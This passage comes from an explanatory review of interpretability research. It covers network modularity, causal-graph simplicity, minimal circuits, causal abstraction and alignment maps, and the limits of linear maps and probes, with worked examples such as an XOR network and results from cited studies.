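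Filan and colleagues also tested whether the clusters come from the structure of the task. They trained networks to add two digits shown side by side, which a network could do by processing each half separately. These networks were more clustered than their shuffled copies (8.46 against 9.18), and by a wider margin than networks that saw the same digit twice and only had to name it (8.92 against 9.04). But clusters also appeared in networks that had memorised random labels for images of pure noise (8.75 against 9.15), a task with no parts to separate. Networks that failed to learn such labels were no more clustered than their shuffled copies.

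In another experiment, they assigned neurons to groups at random and strengthened the connections within each group before training. The pruned digit networks then reached an n-cut of 5.75 with almost the same accuracy as before. So clear clusters can come from a network's starting weights, and finding them doesn't show that the task required them.

### Rotating modules away

These clusters consist of neurons, but we can also describe a layer's activity along other directions. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons with no cut-off at zero, and two outputs. The first hidden neuron copies x₁ to the first output, and the second copies x₂ to the second output. The network has two modules that never interact, and its Q is 0.5. We can rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the next layer:

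h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2,  h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2,  y₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The outputs are still x₁ and x₂, but both hidden neurons now connect to both inputs and both outputs with equal strength, so no division of this graph has a Q above 0. Any linear hidden layer can be rotated this way without changing the outputs, because the rotation and its inverse cancel.

A nonlinearity removes much of this freedom. Suppose the hidden neurons are ReLUs, which cut off at zero like the neurons in the XOR network. On the input (1, −1), the original network outputs (1, 0) and the rotated one outputs (1, −1), so they no longer compute the same function.

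*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the remaining freedom. We can multiply all the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number. This doesn't change which neurons are connected, but it can change any score that depends on the sizes of the weights. If several neurons are always on and off together, we can also mix them, as long as the mixing doesn't change when they are on. Transformers have linear steps too. In an attention head, for example, only the product of the matrices that read and write its values affects the output, so we can rotate the values between them freely.

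Since a poor choice of directions can hide modules, a better choice might reveal them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) investigates whether rotations and similar transformations can bring out modules that the neurons don't show. But we have to limit which transformations we allow. If we can freely rotate the inputs and outputs of a linear layer, we can always reduce its weights to one-to-one connections, so every linear layer would count as perfectly modular.

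### A basis taken from the network

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) derives the directions from the network's activity. The method first drops directions along which a layer's activations hardly vary, and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then measures how strongly each direction affects the next layer, drops those with almost no effect, and rotates the others to make the interactions between layers as sparse as possible. Finally, it draws a graph of the interactions and searches for modules by maximising the modularity score Q.

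The method worked fairly well on a small image classifier. Keeping 25 connections between each pair of layers was enough to hold its accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. One direction separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did, and correcting its value on each image raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction for that distinction.

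In five transformers trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock), the researchers expected to find a module for each frequency the network used. They found this only sometimes, and they had to adjust the resolution specially to get their clearest example.

Using their new directions in GPT-2, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions if they accepted a 0.1 rise in the loss, which is fairly large. But they could remove nearly as many using principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The new directions were no easier to interpret, and the graphs showed no evidence of modules. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the method failed because it allows no more features than a layer has dimensions, so it cannot represent features in superposition.

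### Charging for long wires

Another option is to train networks to be modular. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave every neuron a position on a plane and added a penalty to the training loss for each connection, equal to the size of its weight times its length. During training they also swapped neurons within a layer whenever this shortened the wiring. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

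One network had to compute two formulas that shared no inputs, and it split into two separate halves. Its error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. For another formula, the error rose about tenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, while accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%.

Modules with separate wiring can still perform the same task. A network trained on modular addition developed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting, in which the modules correct one another's errors. We could identify the modules from the wiring, but we would need ablation to learn that they contribute to the same answer.

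*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the wiring cost to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for extracting modules and working out what they do. Like networks trained to have sparse weights, these networks might do a task differently from ordinary ones.

### A subspace for each part of the world

More recent work tests whether ordinary training separates independent parts of the world without such a penalty. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and one of 432 tokens stood for the combination of all five. Nothing in the data indicated that the tokens had parts.

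To predict the next token, the network has to track what it has learned about the state of each process. A joint representation stores a probability for every combination of states. Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional state space, so there are 3⁵ = 243 probabilities. Because they have to add up to 1, they vary in 242 dimensions. A factored representation stores separate probabilities for each process, which takes only 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. It loses no information if the processes remain independent given the tokens.

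The trained network used 11 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Its activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but Shai and colleagues found the same tendency toward a smaller representation in a network with 480. When they varied one process at a time, each changed the activations mostly within its own subspace, and the subspaces were nearly perpendicular.

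They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Each genuine token carries information about all five processes, but the network can't distinguish it from a random token, which carries none. Its beliefs about the processes should therefore become correlated, and a factored representation loses information about those correlations. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded to more dimensions, which improved their predictions.

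This is some of the best evidence that a network can have its own bias toward a simple ontology. Early in training, "five separate processes" described the network better than it described the data. The test also uses subspaces rather than neurons, so rotating the activations wouldn't change the result. However, Shai and colleagues knew the five processes in advance and used them to find the subspaces. Doing this for a language model trained on ordinary text would require a way to discover the factors. They also measured only how the network stores information, so the experiment doesn't show whether the computations that use it are modular.

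### Why training might produce modules

Research on evolution suggests two reasons to expect modules. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated circuits whose goal kept switching between "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)" and the same formula with OR in the middle. The circuits developed a separate module for each XOR, so that only the last step had to change when the goal did. Circuits with a fixed goal usually didn't develop modules. In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that networks could also evolve modules under a fixed goal if selection penalized connections.

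Ordinary training has only rough equivalents of these pressures. Penalties on large weights act somewhat like connection costs, but in experiments by Filan and colleagues they had irregular effects and sometimes made networks much less modular than their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, expecting different regions to specialise. The n-cut was 7.96, between the values for lines alone (7.36) and digits alone (8.88), so there was no sign of extra modules. This differs somewhat from switching goals, since the networks saw both kinds of picture throughout training.

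A third argument concerns the learning coefficient λ, which is lower when a network's weights can change in more ways without raising the loss. Suppose the loss depends on two weights as w₁²w₂², and both weights are zero. We can change either weight alone without raising the loss, but not both together. If the weights were in modules that didn't interact, changing one wouldn't affect whether we could change the other. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that modular networks should therefore tend to have a lower λ, and that training favors networks with a low λ. They call the argument heuristic and note that there may be many more non-modular solutions, in which case the best solution might well not be modular.

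The most general argument for modularity is based on compositional sparsity. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that deep networks of reasonable size can approximate any function built from a manageable number of simpler functions, each depending on only a few variables. This includes every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The theorem shows that such a decomposition exists, but not that a trained network uses it. The simpler functions also don't have to form modules. For example, a circuit in which every gate takes two inputs meets the condition even if its connections don't cluster into separate groups.

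### Networks without modules

So some networks may have no modular description. The results for GPT-2 are what we would expect if it were one of them, but also if its modules needed more directions than the method allowed or were too small for Q to separate. To rule out modules, we would have to say which changes of basis are allowed and show that none of them reveals any modules. Parameter decomposition avoids part of this problem by looking for mechanisms that don't all run on every input, whether or not their wiring is separate.

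A network can also be easy to understand without being modular. In the two-neuron XOR network, both neurons receive both inputs and feed the same output. If we count connections and ignore their sizes, no division of the network has a Q above 0, so Q gives us no reason to separate "at least one input is on" from "both are on". The four-neuron version contains two complete circuits with no neurons in common, but its highest Q is also 0 because the circuits share their inputs and output. Anyone who relied on Q would treat the whole network as one module and miss both the concepts and the redundant circuit.

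## Simplicity of the causal graph

Unlike the modularity score Q, which counts links without regard to direction, a causal graph shows which way influence runs. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while the other variables stay fixed. A simplicity criterion based on causal graphs favors the variables and arrows that account for a system with the fewest arrows, or with the shortest description of what the arrows do.

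### Which arrows a graph needs

Researchers developed much of the theory for data they could observe but not experiment on, such as medical records. The causal Markov condition connects a graph to data of this kind. It requires that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variables it doesn't affect tell us nothing more about it. Suppose rain wets a road and the wet road causes skids. If we already know whether the road is wet, hearing that it rained shouldn't change our estimate of the number of skids. For n variables, the condition amounts to

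P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

The Markov condition can't select a graph by itself, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables fits any data. Minimality rules out graphs with unnecessary arrows: a graph is minimal if it meets the Markov condition but would stop meeting it if we deleted any arrow.

Faithfulness is a stronger requirement that every independence in the data follow from the graph, so that none is an accident of the particular probabilities. We will call it causal faithfulness to distinguish it from behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness. The usual argument for it is that an accidental independence requires probabilities that balance exactly, which would almost never happen if each were chosen at random.

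Several graphs often remain because different graphs can imply the same independences. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. For example, "rain wets the road, which causes skids" implies that rain and skids are independent given whether the road is wet. The reversed chain, in which skids cause a wet road and the wet road causes rain, implies the same independence. Choosing between Markov equivalent graphs takes more than the independences they imply.

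### Describing cause and mechanism separately

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, use description length to choose. A causal graph splits the joint distribution into one piece for each variable, giving its probabilities for each setting of its direct causes. They accept a graph only if describing the pieces separately takes no more bits than describing the whole distribution at once:

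K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = K(P(X₁ | direct causes of X₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ | direct causes of Xₙ))

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the two sides only have to be equal up to a constant. The idea is that a cause and the mechanism it acts on usually have separate origins, so knowing one shouldn't help us describe the other. If they share information, the sum on the right counts that information twice and is too long.

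In their main example, X is a switch that is equally likely to be in either position, and Y is a measurement that follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the switch. If X is the cause, we can describe the data with a fair coin for the switch and a bell curve that shifts with its position. To describe Y as the cause, we need a curve with two humps and a rule that gives the probability of each switch position for each measurement. The two probabilities must be equal exactly midway between the humps and change at a rate that fits the humps' spacing and width. If we altered the rule but not the humps, the measurements for each switch position would no longer follow a bell curve. This coincidental match between the rule and the humps is enough to reject Y as the cause, even before we consider the alternative.

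For two variables, Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the total for one direction is at most about twice the total for the other. The rule is hard to apply as stated because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable and, as *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) acknowledges, nobody can determine a joint distribution completely from data.

### A coin, some noise and a noisy copy

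Suppose X is a fair coin, N is independent noise that equals 1 with probability 0.1, and Y = X xor N. Y is then a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. Any two of these variables determine the third, so we could use any pair to describe the situation.

| Pair | How the two are related | Arrows needed |
|---|---|---|
| X and N | Independent by construction | 0 |
| Y and N | Independent, since Y is 1 half the time whether N is 0 or 1 | 0 |
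| X and Y | Equal 90% of the time | 1 |

Counting arrows rules out the pair (X, Y) and leaves the other two tied. Measuring the arrows in bits doesn't break the tie, and neither could any other rule based only on the probabilities, because swapping X and Y leaves every probability unchanged.

If we draw all three variables, the arrows can run from X and N to Y, or from Y and N to X. Both graphs are minimal, but neither is causally faithful. The first implies that X and N are independent, but not that Y and N are. Y and N are independent only because the coin is fair.

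The tie breaks if the coin is biased. If X is 1 with probability 0.6, then Y is 1 with probability 0.6 when N is 0 and 0.4 when N is 1. The pair (Y, N) now needs an arrow, so counting arrows selects (X, N). Janzing and Schölkopf's rule now also selects X as the cause of Y. With X as the cause, we need two numbers, 0.6 for the coin and 0.1 for the error rate. With Y as the cause, we need three, 0.58 for the probability that Y is 1, and 0.93 and 0.14 for the probability that X is 1 when Y is 1 and when Y is 0. At 10 bits per number, the description takes 20 bits with X as the cause and 30 with Y as the cause.

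Interpretability experiments can have the same kind of accidental independence as the exactly fair coin, because researchers often balance their test inputs so that each answer is equally common.

### Choosing variables before arrows

The usual methods of causal inference, which owe much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, start from a list of variables, such as X and Y, and look for causal arrows between them. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that much of the result depends on which variables are on the list. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, may reason correctly about the wrong variables.

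Garrabrant starts instead from a bare set of possible states, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. A variable is any way of sorting the states into groups. A factorization is a set of variables for which choosing one value of each always picks out exactly one state. Apart from a single variable with four values, these four states have three factorizations:

- the first bit and the second bit
- the first bit and whether the bits differ
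- the second bit and whether the bits differ

If X is the first bit and Y is the second, N indicates whether they differ, so these are the three pairs in the table. The number of factorizations grows quickly with the number of states. A system with eight states has 1,681, and one with 16 states, such as four on-off neurons, has more than 181 billion.

A factorization also orders variables. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is a strict subset of the other's. If the factors are X and N, the history of X is {X} and the history of Y is {X, N}, so X comes before Y. Garrabrant proves that this order holds in every model where X and N share no factors and N isn't constant, including models with extra hidden factors.

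This partly answers Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue". In Garrabrant's version, a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could define "bleen" to mean "blue and 0, or green and 1". Colour and number each depend on one factor, but bleen depends on both, so it is a derived concept whatever words a language has.

To use this on data, however, we must know which independences reflect the structure. With a fair coin, N is independent of both X and Y. No factored set can make both independences structural, because the first would put X before Y and the second would put Y before X. At least one must therefore be accidental, but we can't tell which from the probabilities. Garrabrant also leaves open whether any algorithm could always work out the order that a list of independences implies.

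### Coarse graphs of a known network

We don't need to infer the causal arrows in a trained network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that we already know all the low-level causal facts, since we have the weights and can calculate the effect of any change. In that sense the network is its own most detailed causal graph, but we still have to decide which coarser variables to draw.

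Causal abstraction is a test for a proposed coarse graph. The researcher first chooses an alignment map, which here gives each of the graph's variables its own group of neurons. The graph passes if every intervention on its variables has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the neurons. Geiger and colleagues show that a coarse graph that passes can differ from the detailed one in three ways: it can leave variables out, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of a variable. They also extend the theory to variables spread over overlapping groups of neurons, which is necessary to cover features in superposition.

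In the two-neuron XOR network, let A be "at least one input is on" and B be "both are on", with an output of 1 when A is true and B is false. The neuron h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2, and we merge the last two values into "A is true". If we force A and B both to be true, the network's total is −1 or 0, depending on whether we set h₁ to 1 or 2. Both totals count as a 0, as the graph predicts. The other combinations match too. But if we set h₁ to 5, a value it never normally takes, and h₂ to 1, the total is 3 and the prediction fails. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test, so the researcher decides whether this counts against the graph.

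In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the interchange-intervention accuracy. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each match as a piece of evidence for the proposed graph. This measures how well a candidate does, but it doesn't rank the candidates that pass. Three graphs of the XOR network would pass on the values its neurons normally take:

| Graph | Internal variables | Arrows |
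|---|---|---|
| Inputs straight to output | None | 2 |
| Inputs to A and B, then to output | 2, each true or false | 6 |
| The network itself | 2, each a number | 6 |

Of the graphs that pass the test, the one with the fewest arrows is the first, which only restates the network's behavior. Every network has such a graph. The most detailed graph that passes is the network itself. We can therefore use simplicity to select A and B only after deciding how much internal detail the graph should have. The test also does not penalize complicated alignment maps, and a sufficiently complicated one can make almost any graph pass.

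### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Research on circuits mostly avoids inventing new variables. The nodes are the network's own neurons or attention heads, and the aim is to find the smallest subgraph that does the task alone. But "smallest" has several meanings here too. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate four of them with six components whose outputs a final step combines by XOR:

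v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ xor x₂,  v₆ = 0

The whole network outputs x₂, because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅.

| Kind of circuit | What has to break it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | As above, and no other circuit is smaller | v₁ |

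The last two circuits suggest different ontologies. One reads x₂ directly, while the other computes it from x₁ and whether the inputs differ, much as we could recover the noisy copy Y from X and N. Counting components selects v₁, but v₁ isn't the whole mechanism, because removing only v₂ from the intact network changes the output from x₂ to x₁ xor x₂. The rule from parameter decomposition lets us remove the unimportant parts in any combination, so v₆ is the only part we could leave out.

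In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván find similar problems with criteria from a well-known study of a language model circuit. In one of their examples, node A does the task, while a second node always outputs −1 and a third always outputs +1. The three nodes together count as a minimal circuit, because removing either constant alone ruins the result. Yet A alone also passes every test. If we draw the two constants as a single node that outputs 0, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, although the computation hasn't changed. Whether a circuit counts as minimal therefore depends on how finely the researcher divided the network.

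They also consider a backup node that takes over only when the main one fails. The smallest circuit needs only one of the two nodes, while the study's completeness criterion requires both. Niels and Iván think there are arguments on each side. The backup belongs in the circuit if we want to know what would happen after damage to the network, but probably not if we want to know what produced a particular output.

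### The cost of finding the smallest

Even when we have settled on a meaning, the search may be infeasible. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuits of neurons in simple layered networks. Deciding whether a circuit of a given size can reproduce the network's output on one input is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs probably makes the problem harder still. The difficulty remains even if the networks are shallow, or if we accept a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

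Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find, at least for one input. We put the components in some order and remove them from the front. The network works with nothing removed and fails with everything removed, so at some point removing one more component must break it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 10 tests for 1,000 components. But this guarantees only that one component of the resulting circuit matters, and the rest could be idle.

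Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automatic method, which removes components one at a time and keeps any whose removal would noticeably change the behavior, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to solve the harder problems. That would help explain why different searches return different circuits. Their results concern the worst case. Trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this.

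Hadad and colleagues show that removing components one at a time does give a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The test in the six-component example isn't monotonic, because v₁ passes but v₁ and v₂ together fail. They prove that a test is monotonic if it requires the circuit to keep matching the network for all values that the components outside it could take over a range of inputs, and counts every combination of those values as possible.

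With a monotonic test, the researchers can also put an upper limit on how much larger a circuit is than the smallest one. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Any working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the smallest collection of components that meets this condition can't be larger than the smallest circuit. In some runs, the circuit they found was exactly this size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

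They then applied verification software to small image classifiers. This software can prove that a bound holds over a continuous range of inputs. They compared circuits tested only on sampled inputs with circuits whose outputs were proved to stay close to the network's on all inputs within a small distance of the samples.

| Images | Size, sampled test | Share that held nearby | Size, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
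| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger, which means much of the others' apparent simplicity came from testing too few inputs. Proving each circuit took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for sampling, and the software can't yet handle the largest models. A proved circuit can still give a partial account, because this experiment set everything outside the circuit to zero. That can hide a lot, as the six-part graph for the princess sentence showed.

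### When interventions break a tie

Rival minimal descriptions can arise because some combinations of values never occur. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, gives the example of a controller that uses two hazard sensors to decide whether to brake, steer or continue. Both sensors are necessary if they can show any combination, but if they only show 00 or 11, either one is enough, and there are two equally small descriptions of the information the controller needs. Simas proves that when every combination of inputs is possible, exactly one smallest set of inputs preserves the decisions.

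For a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks, 11 blocks were enough to preserve its decisions on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 were necessary when every combination of block values was allowed. Some combinations of hidden-neuron values also don't occur unless we intervene to produce them. In the two-neuron XOR network, h₂ is never on while h₁ is off, so two accounts of the network's last step agreed until we forced that case.

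Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure. They start with a list of causal models that all fit the observations. They find an intervention for which two models predict different results, carry it out on the real system, and discard every model that predicted the wrong result. They repeat this until the remaining models make the same predictions for every intervention within a chosen cost limit. If the true model was on the list, those predictions must be correct. They also prove that no method based on observation alone can guarantee this, however much data it has.

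Researchers tested image classifiers on pictures of three digits in which ink colour varied with the size of the number. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from shape-based ones. Establishing which property a network was using took an average of 13.6 edits per picture.

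A tie remains if the surviving models agree on every allowed intervention. Suppose a network stores the coin example in four neurons, one for each possible state. Flipping X while holding N fixed is the same change as flipping Y while holding N fixed, so we can describe anything we do to those neurons using either X and N or Y and N. But if the network computes Y from X and N and stores it in a separate neuron, overwriting that neuron leaves X unchanged, which rules out the graph in which Y causes X.

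Interventions can also rule out wrong candidates without leaving a correct one. In some of Khanzadeh and colleagues' tests, the network bypassed a unit that every candidate model relied on. The procedure could still finish normally and certify a false model, and nothing in the result would reveal the error. Twenty more random interventions exposed the error in 69% of the certificates that covered changes to that unit.

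## The cost of the map from system to description

Every test of a causal model depends on the alignment map from the system to the model, and a sufficiently complicated map can make almost any description fit. Philosophers debated this problem well before it arose for neural networks.

### Rocks and waterfalls

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. Suppose the automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second, and we can label four of these in order as r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If r₁ and r₃ count as A, and r₂ and r₄ count as B, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes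 this theorem, which covers any automaton without inputs or outputs and any number of steps.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the map must also be right about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the rock had started in a state that counts as B, it should have moved to one that counts as A, and our list gives no reason to expect that. But Chalmers found this condition too weak by itself, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton without inputs. The dial records the starting state, the clock records the number of steps, and the map assigns an automaton state to each pair of readings. He therefore required structured parts as well. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes his proposal as treating the automaton's state as a list of components, each with its own part of the physical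 system. Those parts must affect one another as the automaton's rule requires. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) rejects the rock as a computer on similar grounds, adding that a computer needs robust states and a physical way to write them in and read them out.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies differently to a version of the argument about waterfalls. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he imagines trying to use a waterfall to calculate chess moves. One program would turn a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall, and another would turn the final state into a move. If those programs could find the move just as quickly without the waterfall, the waterfall isn't helping. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) sets a stricter condition, requiring us to demonstrate the match between the waterfall and chess using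 a kind of computation too weak to solve the chess problem or the waterfall problem itself.

### Every algorithm in every network

A trained network has separate parts, and we can test what it does in states it wasn't in, so it seems to satisfy Chalmers. Yet a free map can still do the work. Suppose we add a layer to the start of the two-neuron XOR network that only copies the inputs a and b. We want to show that this layer already contains the variable D, "the inputs differ", so we choose the map

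(a, b) → (a, D), where D = a xor b

The map loses no information, because a and D together determine b. To turn D on while keeping a at 1, we solve for b, which must be 0, and set the copied inputs to (1, 0). The network then correctly outputs 1. Every other swap of D also gives the right output, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100% even though the layer only copies its inputs.

The algorithm "output D" needs no logic gates, but the map from the system to this description has to compute an XOR. Counting the map's gates as part of the description removes the apparent saving. Gauderis and colleagues similarly include an interpretation cost in the length of an explanation.

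Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
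- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, the algorithm matches the network on every intervention that uses values which real inputs, or earlier interventions of the same kind, can produce. The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input and compute the value each variable should have. It puts each variable in one coordinate and keeps everything else in the spare ones. After a swap, the inverse map returns activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

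Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second condition, if we ignore rounding. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from data.

They therefore tried to learn maps, using reversible neural networks of different sizes. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The language model, a Pythia with 410 million weights, began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of its training.

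| Map | When the algorithm aligned almost perfectly |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Throughout training, and with random weights |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Mostly the same, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Later in training |
| Linear | Only approximately, at the end of training |

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained model, which can't do the task, so the only evidence for this result is the experiment. The algorithm also aligned with smaller Pythia models that never learned the task. In a separate test on small networks that compared pairs of inputs, a complex map scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. With linear maps, the variables seemed much harder to find in the third layer of the trained network, but with nonlinear maps this difference between layers disappeared.

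One algorithm for comparing pairs stayed near 50% accuracy with every map, probably because the nonlinear map was too small. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences about giving used names that had not appeared in the map's training. We would expect this if the map had learned how to make the network produce particular names, so testing on new names is a useful check.

We therefore learn very little when an unrestricted map passes. The size of the smallest map that passes is more informative, since it shrank as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much accuracy should justify a larger map. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists precautions that make it harder, though not impossible, for a contrived map to pass, such as giving each variable a separate group of parts and changing several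 variables at once.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, because the map still lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they say that not every such claim is a good explanation. If a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, we might explain this by saying that the child checks whether the pictures in each pair are the same and then compares the results. We would then expect the child to succeed with new pictures too, but a map that works only for the pictures we tested gives us no reason to expect that.

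### What a linear map assumes

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations. This restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear search may miss it.

One reason to accept the restriction is that a network's layers also work with weighted sums. If a linear map can read a variable, the next layer can usually read it in one step, but the rest of the network might be unable to read a variable that requires an eight-layer map. Geiger and colleagues offer a second reason, that variables encoded in a way native to the network are more likely to predict what it does with new inputs. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

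Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the distance along that direction, and a linear map can't separate the two. But in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, although some variables needed several dimensions.

Linear maps can also find a variable such as D in a layer before the network has computed it. In the layer that only copies a and b, we can use a + b and a − b as the coordinates and count D as true when a + b is 1. Swapping a + b then always gives the right output, because the next two neurons receive only that sum.

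Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can even find variables that the network never uses. Their example is a language model that supposedly makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model of English does this. Suppose an activation g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and later layers ignore it. Another activation, n, is −1 for all these singular subjects, and the verb becomes plural if n rises above 0. We can also describe these activations with the coordinates g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for a man. Changing g to 1 then makes the verb plural, but only because we chose to hold n − g at 0, which forces n to become 1.

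They call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever the activations contain one direction that separates the inputs and another that controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart. Under stricter conditions, pure rotations can also produce one.

This can mislead people when the variable is plausible. When adding 27 and 64, a person carries a one, and researchers had proposed that language models might do the same. If Llama 3.1 8B has a "carry" variable, turning it off should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but Sutter and colleagues found it by adding a small linear step to the rotation. When they removed the two-dimensional subspace that contained it, accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and for removals of random subspaces. This suggests that the model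 doesn't rely on that subspace to carry, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, so the arithmetic seems to have come from the map.

The proposed variable therefore has to pass ablation as well as swapping. Sutter and colleagues also recommend plotting the subspace. When they plotted it for a genuine variable (whether the subject is singular or plural), the direction that separated the inputs could line up with the direction that changed the output. For the parasite features, the two directions were at right angles.

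### Probes and what counts as a high score

Much of this repeats an older debate about probes, which are small models that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, while a nonlinear probe is often a network with one hidden layer. Unlike an alignment map, a probe maps only from activations to the concept, so it can't be used to determine whether the network uses the concept.

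A probe can learn a concept by itself instead of reading it from the activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. For a probe that reads parts of speech, a control task gives every word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The activations can't represent these labels as such, so the probe has to memorise them. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a simpler one scores 96% and 70%. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but its success is better evidence that the activations represent them.

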